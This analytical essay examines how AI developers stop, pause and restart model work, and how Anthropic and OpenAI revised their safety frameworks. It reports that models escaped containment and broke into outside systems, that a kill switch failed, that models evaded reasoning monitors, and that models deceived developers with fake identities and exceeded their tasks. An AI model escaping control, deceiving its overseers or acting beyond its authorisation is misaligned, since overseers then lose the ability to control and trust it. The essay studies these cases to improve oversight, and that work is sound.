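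The August case concerns keeping a withdrawal in force. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August, it removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT, according to Willison's *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (2025). Many users objected, and OpenAI began to reverse the withdrawal the next day, when Altman announced in a post that Willison also reproduced that Plus subscribers could keep using GPT-4o. The model returned that weekend behind a setting for older models, according to Thurrott's *ChatGPT’s Model Picker Brings Back 4o Model Alongside New GPT-5 Controls*. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025) reported that Altman announced its return for paying customers generally on Tuesday 12 August.

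This is weak evidence about a safety stop, because OpenAI had removed the model to simplify its product and lost little by giving in. Executives who believed a model was dangerous would have a better reason to refuse, and could explain it to customers. But they would also face more pressure, because a safety stop would usually take away the best model and leave users with something worse, whereas in August users lost an old model and got a newer one.

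OpenAI eventually retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, with about two weeks' notice. By then, only 0.1 percent of users were still choosing the model each day, according to OpenAI (2026). Developers could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface. This was deliberate and harmless, but in a safety stop it would have been a serious gap, because people could have kept using the dangerous model. Altman had also promised "plenty of notice" before any later removal, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*. A company that makes such promises should reserve the right to withdraw a dangerous model without notice.

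### A specification that someone can test

A company could replace a vague promise to pause with requirements like these, which cover a training run that it stops because of poor security. The numbers are only examples.

| Requirement | What the company writes down | How to check it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum time | The chips stop within 30 minutes of the order, and within two hours nobody can load the checkpoint | Compare the time of the order with the computer logs |
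| Covered activities | The run, any run that starts from its checkpoints, and any new run of similar size | Ask several engineers to sort the same list of proposed jobs |
| Proof | Logs of chip use, checkpoint access and permissions, which the stopped team can't edit | Start a harmless job that breaks the rule and see whether an auditor finds it |
| Owner | One named executive, with a deputy | Call them on a Sunday |
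| Release condition | Hired attackers fail to steal a dummy copy of the weights in four weeks | Have two people judge the same sample evidence |
| Exceptions | Written consent from a second person outside the project, an expiry date and a limit on the total | Submit an unjustified request and see whether it succeeds |

The right maximum time for carrying out a stop depends on the danger. Half an hour is fast enough for a training run that may become dangerous next month, but far too slow for an agent that is attacking another company. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* offers a sensible general rule: people must be able to detect and interrupt an unsafe action before the system can complete it.

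The conditions for resuming operation get the least attention. *The Law of Stop* examines forty laws, policies and other governance documents and finds binding requirements to stop in only seven, none of which fully sets out when operation may resume. Anthropic had the same problem in June 2026, because the government's letter did not detail its concern and so did not make clear what would resolve it. Over the next 18 days, Anthropic worked with officials and trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Selected US organisations regained access to Mythos from 26 June and users of Anthropic's own products regained access to Fable on 1 July, with the cloud companies to follow.

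Returning in stages is a good idea for a voluntary stop too, since the company can halt again if the first group of users finds a problem. If a release condition turns out to be badly chosen, the company should be able to change it, but only with the second person's consent and a written explanation of what it has learned since the order.

### Partial tests on live systems

A company can test much of this by choosing a training run that nobody needs urgently and ordering the engineers on duty to pause it without warning. Testers would time the pause, check that the software didn't restart the job, and try to load the checkpoint from another team's account. If the run used 1,000 chips at a hypothetical $3 an hour each, a two-hour pause would waste $6,000.

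The company could test a stop on a released model by sending 1 percent of requests to an older model for an hour and looking for errors. OpenAI already tries new models on a small number of users before launch, so it has most of the tools it needs. A test on 1 percent of traffic wouldn't show whether the company has enough computers to run the older model for everyone, so it would have to raise the share in steps, at a quiet time of day.

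A company can easily test its cloud partners with a harmless model. It would put the model on each partner's platform, request its removal on a Saturday night, and then try to use it from several countries, which is a better check than asking the partner to confirm that it is gone. Engineers could also block one department's access to the current model for a day, then check the logs to see whether people borrowed colleagues' accounts.

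Tests that last a few hours measure speed and find leaks, but they barely test whether people will keep a stop in force under pressure. Full exercises can simulate some of that pressure. A company could also pause one unimportant run for a month and set a real condition for restarting it. It would count the requests for exceptions, record who approved them, and check whether the run restarted before its owner had the required evidence.

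## How OpenAI's stop conditions worked in practice in 2026

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI paused training or held back a model four times. The models included Astra, which it released in September as GPT-6 Astra, and the planned successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. These episodes are the best evidence so far of how a leading developer behaves near its own thresholds, although most of what outsiders know about them comes from OpenAI.

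| | Hugging Face pause, July | Astra pause, 7 August | Training halt, late September | GPT-6.1 Astra, 28 September |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | Agents escaped a test and broke into another company's systems | OpenAI could not rule out Critical hacking ability | A model escaped from a restricted training environment | The model did worse than its predecessor on two safety tests |
| Who decided | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated, but the head of safety systems explained the decision |
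| What stopped | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release, and some research jobs | Astra work that did not meet new security controls | Training of the latest models | A release planned for October |
| What continued | Research jobs that OpenAI had checked individually | Astra work that met the controls | Not stated | Work on the same base model |
| How long it lasted | Two weeks, but longer for the largest run | 27 days until release | Unclear, but probably over by November | Permanent for this version |
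| What ended it | Stricter isolation, monitoring and alignment requirements | OpenAI's judgement that its safeguards were sufficient | OpenAI's stated condition was confidence in additional safeguards | Nothing, but a successor came out in November |
| Did the framework require it? | Not clearly | It required stronger safeguards, but arguably not a halt | Perhaps | Perhaps |

The row on who decided is nearly empty because OpenAI's posts about the July and August stops refer to the decision-maker only as "we". They don't mention the Safety Advisory Group or the board's safety committee. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the chief executive or a designee would have made the final decision. Outsiders can't tell whether Sam Altman accepted a recommendation to stop, chose a weaker measure than the one recommended, or acted before anyone had made a recommendation.

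### From the Hugging Face breach to the Astra pause

OpenAI was running its own cybersecurity tests on the models that attacked Hugging Face in July. OpenAI explained in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that the models had reduced safeguards so that testers could see their full abilities, and that nobody had told the models to target Hugging Face. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them and also compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company wasn't monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

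OpenAI first stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters on jobs that could execute code or reach the internet. It soon restored code execution in a more secure form, then reviewed the jobs one at a time to decide which could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). During the pause, staff strengthened the research systems, tried to break into them, and extended the monitoring.

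The framework did not clearly require any of this. OpenAI had rated its earlier models no higher than High for hacking. If OpenAI finds evidence that its safeguards aren't working, the framework commits it to checking the evidence and reviewing the safeguards, but not to pausing.

Astra was not involved in the breach. It came close to the Critical threshold for cybersecurity in early August, when a few days of internal tests showed large gains in programming and hacking. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. On the night of 6 August OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this threshold, and it announced the finding the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical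 cyber capabilities* (2026).

OpenAI acted quickly compared with the month or so that Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed. It also acted on a lower standard of proof than its own framework required, since that framework has no general rule-out standard.

But the pause covered only Astra work that did not yet meet the new security controls, which included isolated test environments, limits on network access and better protection for the weights. OpenAI also began to monitor every use of Astra as an agent. On 18 August a "significant number" of Astra jobs were still waiting to move to the new environments, and OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work first. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold, while smaller training runs continued.

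OpenAI didn't publish the size of any of these runs, so outsiders can't tell whether they were a cautious way to test the safeguards or a loophole that let the company make most of the large run's progress.

OpenAI had also decided early that it would eventually release Astra, as Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported three days after the announcement. OpenAI then only had to decide when the safeguards were good enough, which is much easier for a company than deciding whether to release the model at all.

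### What the framework required in August

Read strictly, the framework's instruction to halt further development at Critical required OpenAI to stop all work to make Astra more capable. OpenAI never ordered a stop that broad, but it would have had at least two defences if anyone had accused it of breaking its own rule.

OpenAI could have argued that the trigger hadn't occurred, because the instruction applies when a model has Critical ability, and until September OpenAI said only that it could not rule this out. It could also have argued that any halt was already over, because it had "specified" adequate safeguards when it listed its new controls, within a day of the finding. On that reading, the strongest sentence in the framework would have required halting Astra for a few hours.

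A critic could reply that listing some controls is different from specifying a Critical standard. The framework describes security practices for High models in detail but has no such list for Critical ones. OpenAI's posts in August and September describe many protections but give no pass mark, such as the number of simulated escape attempts an environment must withstand. If OpenAI had not specified the standard by 28 August, when it restarted the large run, the halt should still have been in force.

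The slowdown was nevertheless not purely voluntary. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described it as required by the framework. This is right if it refers to a less dramatic passage, which requires additional safeguards during development for models that have reached Critical or that OpenAI expects to reach it. Because an expectation is enough, the passage already applied to Astra in August. OpenAI's actions were consistent with it, since the company continued work that had the safeguards and stopped work that lacked them.

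The Astra pause is decent evidence that OpenAI will follow a rule that allows certain work only with certain safeguards in place. It is almost no evidence about whether OpenAI would follow its rule to halt development, because the company never clearly invoked that rule.

### The Critical finding and the release

On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra met the Critical threshold. The evidence in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) was much clearer than the evidence about biological weapons that Anthropic had struggled with. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the answers might have leaked into the training data, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it found and used two flaws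 that nobody had known about. In tests led by experts, it also wrote a file that could run commands on the user's computer when opened in a well-protected browser.

In the same post, OpenAI concluded that Astra's safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm, so it could release the model. It released Astra two days later, on 3 September (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026).

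The two-day gap is less troubling than it looks because OpenAI had been preparing for a Critical finding since 7 August, which makes the relevant interval 27 days. A company that prepares safeguards while the evidence is still coming in will naturally finish soon after the finding. But the sequence also left outsiders almost no time to object to the finding or the case for release once they learned of them.

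OpenAI restricted access to the most dangerous functions. At first, only a small group of testers could do advanced cybersecurity work, with wider access for defenders to follow through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Fortune (2026) reported that only a handful of partners would get the most advanced abilities. OpenAI also accepted a worse product in return for some safety, warning that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

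It is harder to judge whether the safeguards were sufficient. When testers tried to trick the models into giving forbidden hacking help, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests and Sol refused 59 percent. About one attempt in twelve got past Astra's own refusals, although separate classifiers and account monitoring might have caught it. OpenAI also used the hardest tasks from the test behind the Hugging Face breach to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its task. Sol, tested without its usual safeguards, tried to in 56 percent of cases, and Astra never did.

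These are large improvements, and OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date. But OpenAI relies partly on monitoring a model's written reasoning, and it reported that Astra-class models could evade such monitoring, mostly in tests that instructed them to.

On 28 September, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks in its simulations at a higher rate than OpenAI's previous models. According to *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026), the model created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. It often seemed to know that it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets that its reasoning described as real. The institute's tests differed from OpenAI's, so both sets of results could be correct. The institute's results don't prove that the release was a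 mistake, but they supported the opposite answer on the central question and arrived 25 days after the release, too late to inform the decision.

### The September halt and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI restarted its largest reinforcement learning run on 28 August. On Friday 25 September, it disclosed that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which its agents had behaved unexpectedly while searching US government websites. Within hours, it announced another training pause, covering its latest models, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026).

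In its incident report, OpenAI linked the pause to an internal research model's escape from a restricted training environment on 20 September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*. The model exploited a gap in the filter on internet address lookups, and TechSpot also reported that the kill switch failed. Many readers probably assumed that the government incidents had caused the pause, since the timing suggests it.

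If the escape triggered the halt, five days passed before OpenAI announced it, though OpenAI may have stopped the affected run sooner and widened the pause later. Either way, the failed kill switch matters more than the delay, because an order to stop does little if the mechanism doesn't work. OpenAI seems to have discovered the fault during a real escape, when a surprise test on an unimportant run might have revealed it with almost no disruption.

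OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" in place. Nobody outside the company can check whether it has met that condition. OpenAI also said it expected to have to pause again. Condon described the halt as the second time in three months that OpenAI had stopped developing its models. However, the July pause covered only some training, and the September statement does not make clear how much the later halt covered.

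The framework might have required this halt, since an escape is strong evidence that the safeguards during development were not good enough for a Critical model. That depends on whether the models in training were Critical. This is likely for successors to Astra, but OpenAI doesn't appear to have confirmed it.

On Monday 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. The company had planned to launch the model in October in ChatGPT and its programming tool, Codex (The News International, *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests*, 2026). Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what users had asked without checking with them (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). It had done worse than its predecessor on two tests, which measured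 whether it stayed within its authorised task and whether it accurately reported its actions (Kanchwala, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*).

None of the framework's thresholds covers deception itself. OpenAI described the problem as a failure to meet its standards and apparently didn't cite a clause. But the framework may have forbidden the release indirectly. OpenAI must show that a model that can hack as well as Astra won't cause severe harm on its own initiative, and one of the main ways to do this is to show that the model reliably follows instructions. A model that exceeds its instructions and misreports what it did would undermine that argument.

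This is the most impressive of the four decisions, because OpenAI gave up a product instead of delaying it. OpenAI announced this the day before its annual developer event, and Jackson noted that some users were promising to switch to Anthropic. Investors had also been reacting badly to news about model safety, which makes it less likely that OpenAI scrapped the launch for publicity.

OpenAI's sacrifice in withholding GPT-6.1 was limited. GPT-6 Astra stayed on sale, and OpenAI planned to build future versions on the same base model. Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, so customers waited at most about two months beyond the original date for a better model. It remains to be checked how much better GPT-6.2 did than GPT-6.1 on the two tests that blocked GPT-6.1's release, and whether OpenAI set the pass marks before it saw the results.

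### New rules before a new framework

In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the *Preparedness Framework* again before any of its models reached Critical, but Astra reached Critical before it did so. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it would revise the framework to cover training as well as deployment. It was still working on the text on 28 September, and no finished version appears to have come out by late November. Meanwhile, OpenAI had changed its practices considerably and described the changes in a series of posts.

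| Date | New requirement |
| --- | --- |
| 7 August | Monitoring of all agentic uses of Astra, and stricter security controls for stronger models |
| 18 August | Monitoring of all reinforcement learning and tests that involve tools, for models at least as capable as Sol |
| 18 August | Stronger isolation for any job that runs untrusted code, so that one breach does not by itself open a route to the internet |
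| 28 September | A proposal that no frontier reinforcement learning run should continue without structured safety documentation |
| 18 November | Training without an internet connection, and an automatic stop if a model reaches the internet anyway |

The monitoring rules contain a small stop clause that is better drafted than the framework's. If the system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. Unless they can conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The clause sets a trigger, a deadline and a strict standard of proof, and it makes stopping the default. Staff on duty can make the decision without convening executives first. However, "expected to" is weaker than "must", and OpenAI hasn't said what has to happen before the activity resumes.

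The rule is slow for an attack in progress. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects something worrying. If the investigation takes another 30 minutes, an agent could keep going for an hour. That is still much faster than the four days OpenAI took to trace the Hugging Face intrusion to its own agents.

The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) that by November OpenAI also had a mechanism to stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists the announcement of Control Room, a tool for tracking and stopping AI jobs, on November 9. The 35-second figure is welcome after the kill switch failed in September, mainly because someone can test it.

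OpenAI estimated the overhead of monitoring at roughly 20 percent of the inference compute being monitored. Constantin described this as "a fifth of the machine", which overstates it because reinforcement learning alternates between inference, in which the model attempts tasks, and updating the model's weights, and the estimate covers only inference. If inference took up 60 percent of a run's compute (an invented figure), monitoring would add 12 percent to the total, and a 50-day run would take 56 days on the same chips. OpenAI warned that the overhead varied a lot between jobs.

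A leading company can handle an overhead of this size, but it gives managers a permanent reason to ask for exceptions. It could also help test the rule, because if the share of monitored jobs falls when computers are scarce, the company isn't following it.

The September proposal would go furthest, because a run could not continue until somebody had written an argument for its safety. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes full safety cases, of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power, as an aspiration, and its guidelines as early and likely to change. That is honest about the state of the science, but it also means that OpenAI could let a run continue on the basis of a weak argument without breaking any rule.

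All these requirements are probably harder to enforce than anything in the framework that OpenAI has designated under California law, because they are described only in a blog post. OpenAI could drop the 30-minute rule at any time and might not have to tell anyone.

### Two readings of the record

The favourable reading is that OpenAI stops when it has reason to, even when stopping sets it back. It acted four times in less than three months, during a close race with Anthropic and, as far as anyone knows, without an order from a regulator. It held back its largest planned training run, probably for at least four weeks if the hold dates from the July breach. It said the new security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It also acted on Astra while the evidence was still uncertain, which is when critics expected a company to find reasons to continue. Constantin (2026)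 reports in *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* that Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that he was proud the company was erring on the side of caution.

On a sceptical reading, OpenAI gave up little. A good deal of work continued during the Astra pause, and the release followed within a month. OpenAI wrote the standard for its safeguards, tested them and decided that they had passed. Constantin also reported that OpenAI's agents had escaped from their test environments at least three times in the three weeks before the Astra announcement. Any company would have needed to repair its systems after that, so some of the pause may have been downtime that OpenAI would have taken even without a safety framework.

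OpenAI hasn't quantified its losses, and it had not announced a release date for Astra before August, so outsiders can't tell how long the launch was delayed. Its complaint about cost is plausible, but OpenAI benefits if people believe it.

Both readings fit the facts because they concern different questions. Suppose an observer thinks OpenAI is equally likely to be a patient company, which would hold a stop for six months if necessary, or an impatient one, which would give up after six weeks. Either type would probably have behaved as OpenAI did in August, when a few weeks were enough. If the probability of that behavior were 90 percent for the patient type and 80 percent for the impatient type, the observer should raise the chance that OpenAI is patient only from 50 to 53 percent. A company that never stops would be very unlikely to behave this way. If its probability of doing so were 5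 percent, an observer who had thought OpenAI equally likely to be this type or the impatient type should now favor the impatient type by 16 to 1.

OpenAI did stop, contrary to sceptics who expected that no company would, but the record gives little reason to expect it to hold a long stop. A more informative test would come if the safeguards were six months away and a rival was about to take the lead. In August, the missing safeguards were mostly ones that OpenAI's engineers already knew how to build, such as better isolation and wider monitoring. Making a deceptive model honest is harder, so the GPT-6.1 decision is somewhat better evidence than the August stop, though OpenAI could still hope to fix the problem in the next version and was soon able to sell one.

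The repeated stops can also count against OpenAI. It ended the July pause after strengthening its training systems, and restarted its largest run in August under new safety and security requirements. A model escaped from a restricted training environment 23 days after that restart. Either the requirements were too weak or OpenAI had not applied them everywhere. A stop is supposed to last until the danger is under control, and on this evidence OpenAI was too optimistic about when that had happened. Jackson gave the company credit for shelving GPT-6.1 but thought the decision shouldn't be OpenAI's to make.

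### Anthropic's restrictions in the same year

Anthropic had already held back a model because of its hacking ability. AFP (2026) reported that in April 2026 Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of software vulnerabilities, to only about 40 large technology companies through Project Glasswing. A week later, OpenAI announced a limited release of its own cybersecurity model.

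Anthropic's policy probably did not require the restriction. The February rewrite was already in force, and even the policy's July version has no threshold for hacking. Anthropic had also judged the model's catastrophic risk to be low.

Anthropic also paused some training that summer. In mid-August it maintained that it would not have to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). About two weeks later it disclosed that it had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks, after two incidents reported in late July. In one, Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions, according to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026).

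OpenAI, whose framework tells it to halt development at a Critical level of hacking ability, released Astra widely and restricted only its strongest functions. Anthropic, which had no such threshold, had kept all of Mythos Preview from the public. The models and their safeguards differed, and Anthropic released Mythos Preview five months earlier, when defenders had had less time to prepare. Still, anyone predicting the releases from the companies' written rules would probably have expected OpenAI to be the more restrictive.

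## Rewriting the framework as a threshold comes near

A company that writes its own stop clause can also rewrite it. If it does so before the clause applies, it can continue without breaking any rule. The power to amend is therefore part of the stop mechanism, and a test of the clause has to cover it too.

A clause that a company can rewrite binds it only as far as rewriting is costly. Suppose that rewriting the clause would cost a company $2 billion in lost staff, customers and goodwill (an invented figure). If the company cared only about money, it would obey the clause whenever a stop cost less than $2 billion and rewrite it whenever a stop cost more. It might accept a three-week delay but not a year-long pause. Most executives also care about keeping their word, which raises the $2 billion limit but doesn't remove it.

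### Anthropic's eight revisions

Anthropic revised its policy eight times between September 2023 and July 2026. The table lists the main changes and the reasons Anthropic gave for them in its changelog and announcements.

| Version | Main changes | Direction | Anthropic's reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.0, October 2024 | The autonomous-replication threshold becomes a checkpoint, and full testing moves from every three months to every six | Looser | That level of ability would not need ASL-3 safeguards, and frequent tests crowded out better ones |
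| | New threshold for AI research | Tighter | Automated research could outpace testing |
| 2.1, March 2025 | No more promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Looser | Thresholds do not come in neat levels |
| | New threshold for helping state weapons programmes | Tighter | To show which abilities need more than ASL-3 |
| 2.2, May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | Looser | Theft by insiders adds little to the risk |
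| 3.0, February 2026 | No more pause commitment | Looser | One developer cannot contain the risk alone |
| | New Risk Reports and safety roadmap | Tighter | More transparency |
| 3.1, April 2026 | New wording for the research threshold, and a statement that Anthropic may pause anyway | Mostly clearer | Readers had found the text ambiguous |
| 3.2, April 2026 | The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside reviews and approves the reviewers | Tighter | None given |
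| 3.3, May 2026 | New wording for the novel-weapons threshold | Hard to say | To track the danger better |
| 3.4, July 2026 | A steady pace of progress cannot meet the research threshold, and fewer staff must see unredacted reports | Looser | To catch only runaway self-improvement, and to protect sensitive information |
| | Anthropic must disclose redactions | Tighter | It was already doing so |

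Autonomous replication means that a model can copy itself to new computers and keep running there without human help. Anthropic's first policy required ASL-3 safeguards for a model with this ability. Version 2.0 replaced that requirement with a checkpoint, and reaching it has since led only to more testing and faster preparation. Anthropic tested for the checkpoint with tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, and models have since passed that level without a catastrophe. In hindsight, this mostly supports the change, although the agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 showed that autonomous ability can do real damage.

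Anthropic doubled its testing interval after a small breach, in which it finished its latest evaluations three days late. It explained that the old schedule produced rushed work. One lesson it drew from its first year was that the policy needed more flexibility. That may have been right, but if a company relaxes a rule each time it breaks one, its rules will eventually stop constraining it.

Anthropic made both of its spring 2025 revisions just before it had to comply with the rules they changed. It had promised to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models needing the level below, but dropped this promise on 31 March. The tests for ASL-4 would have been due in May, when it activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4. Version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May, widened the group of insiders that the security standard did not have to protect against, from "highly sophisticated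 state-compromised insiders" to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state.

Anthropic justified narrowing the standard by arguing that the weapons threat behind ASL-3 came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model. Those people were more likely to bypass a model's safeguards than to steal the model, and few employees could have stolen the weights. The argument is plausible, but Anthropic could have made it in October 2024, when it last revised the standard. Perhaps nobody examined the wording closely until the company was about to need it.

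The exception for rivals also became broader. According to GovAI, under the first policy Anthropic could loosen its restrictions because of a competitor only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version on, Anthropic could loosen them if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards.

### How the automated-research threshold moved

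In October 2024, Anthropic's threshold was a model that could significantly advance AI development. In March 2025, the company split it in two. A model would cross the lower threshold if it could do all the work of an entry-level researcher, and the upper one if it could dramatically accelerate progress. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic wrote that confidently ruling out the lower threshold was becoming "increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, version 3.0 dropped the lower threshold and left only one, for a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year.

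That sentence could mean doubling the pace of progress or doubling the productivity of researchers. In April Anthropic chose the first meaning, which it said it had intended all along. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that AI would have to make researchers four to nine times as fast to double the overall pace, whereas making them twice as productive would have been enough under the second meaning. Progress also depends on growth in computing power, so the researchers' own improvements would have to arrive two to three times as fast to double the total. Researchers also need computers for their experiments. If labour and experiments contribute equally, tripling the results without more computers takes nine times the labour.

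Under the July revision, Anthropic compares the pace of progress with the earlier pace, rather than with what it would have been without AI tools. It counts a doubling as two years' progress in one, so if effective compute normally grew ninefold a year, it would have to grow 81-fold. Suppose that growth would have slowed to threefold without AI tools, but the tools kept it at ninefold. AI would have doubled the pace compared with what would otherwise have happened, but the threshold would not be met because progress would be no faster than before. Anthropic chose this comparison because such a trend might simply continue at the same speed, whereas the company wanted to catch the start of runaway self-improvement.

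This wording took effect on 8 July. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models as of 15 July had already crossed the threshold, though METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low. In August, Anthropic publicly put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR calculated from the unredacted report that the factor was 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold.

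Probably no one can measure AI progress precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic had to show that a model was far enough below a threshold, and it could hardly have done that with a figure of 1.97. Dropping this standard of proof may have mattered more than any of the new definitions.

Zinner compared three versions of Anthropic's share prospectus. On 26 October, the company warned investors that it might recognise a significant acceleration only after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had happened before and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it stated that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The day before, it had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements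 are compatible because the policy counts acceleration that Anthropic expects as well as acceleration it has observed.

METR concluded that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, AP (2026) reported, but outsiders have little evidence with which to check that finding. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers speed up.

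Under version 3.4, meeting the threshold commits Anthropic to work such as ambitious security research and comprehensive logging of its AI development. Whether it must also delay depends on its competitors. On 30 November it nevertheless announced that it would wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model to improve future ones. Häggström called the offer hopelessly inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He assumed, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of models separated Anthropic from the most dangerous systems, in which case the waits would add up to 84 days.

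Accounts of the accompanying six-week delay differ. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, wrote that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model, while Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported a pause in general releases. Both may be true. None of these steps is in the policy, so Anthropic can drop them without an amendment.

### Changes at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

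OpenAI's first *Preparedness Framework*, from December 2023, rated models from Low to Critical in four areas. OpenAI could release a model only if the risk after safeguards was Medium or below, and could develop it further only if that risk was High or below. The April 2025 revision reduced the four levels to two, which made the text clearer, but it also loosened the framework in several ways. OpenAI added its escape clause, and a halt at Critical now lasted only until the company had "specified" adequate safeguards.

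The revision also removed persuasion from the list of tracked dangers. OpenAI's models had been scoring Medium for persuasion, one level below the score that would have barred their release under the old text. OpenAI argued that its usage rules and its instructions to models were a better way to handle the problem. Google DeepMind evidently disagreed, since it added a threshold for harmful manipulation five months later.

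OpenAI's record is better in biology. In February 2025 the company warned that its models were on the cusp of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. It rewrote the framework two months later, and in July it treated its ChatGPT agent as High in biology and added the required safeguards. The revision came close to the threshold but didn't stop the rule from taking effect. OpenAI announced its next rewrite in August 2026, after Astra had reached the point where the company could not rule out Critical.

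Google DeepMind also loosened some parts of its framework and tightened others. Its February 2025 version was looser about stopping and about what the company would do if rivals did less, but more specific about security, with a recommended level for each threshold. The company said the benefit of such measures depends on how widely the industry adopts them. In September 2025 it extended safety reviews to some internal uses. Between those two revisions, Gemini 2.5 Pro triggered the company's early warning for hacking. Google DeepMind sped up its work on safeguards and kept the model on the market. The original framework would probably have allowed that too, since a hold was only one of the responses it listed.

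### The dispute over version 3.0

When Anthropic announced its biggest change, it said openly that it was restructuring the policy before its models reached the higher levels. It explained that evidence about thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous, governments had moved slowly, and one company could not implement some of the planned safeguards alone. The strictest security standard proposed by RAND, a research institute, was "currently not possible" for anyone. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels so loosely that compliance was easy, but it thought that would go against the purpose of the policy.

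Karnofsky argues that rigid promises go wrong because companies make them before they know what the dangers and tests will look like. In *responsible scaling policy v3* (2026), he points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, but grants that people could easily get the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast". He also maintains that pausing alone was never a core goal. The aims Anthropic listed in its announcement support him: to push its own staff to build safeguards, encourage other companies, build agreement about the risks, and prepare for dangers that would need government help. But Anthropic wrote that list in 2026, after it had decided to drop the pause.

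Critics reply that staff and supporters had been told the policy was binding, and the documents offer considerable support for this. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opens by describing the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards. In its announcement of version 2.0, quoted in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, Anthropic assured readers that this commitment remained. Readers could see that Anthropic was able to change its own policy, but they had reason to expect that it wouldn't use that power to remove the central promise. The critics are probably right about what Anthropic led people to believe, but Karnofsky's case is stronger on whether the promise was wise.

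GovAI compared three things that Anthropic could have done:

- It could have kept the commitment and paused when necessary, at the risk of falling behind and losing its ability to do safety research.
- It could have kept the commitment and used the escape clause. That would have given it a reason to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot.
- It could drop the commitment, explain why, and add other measures.

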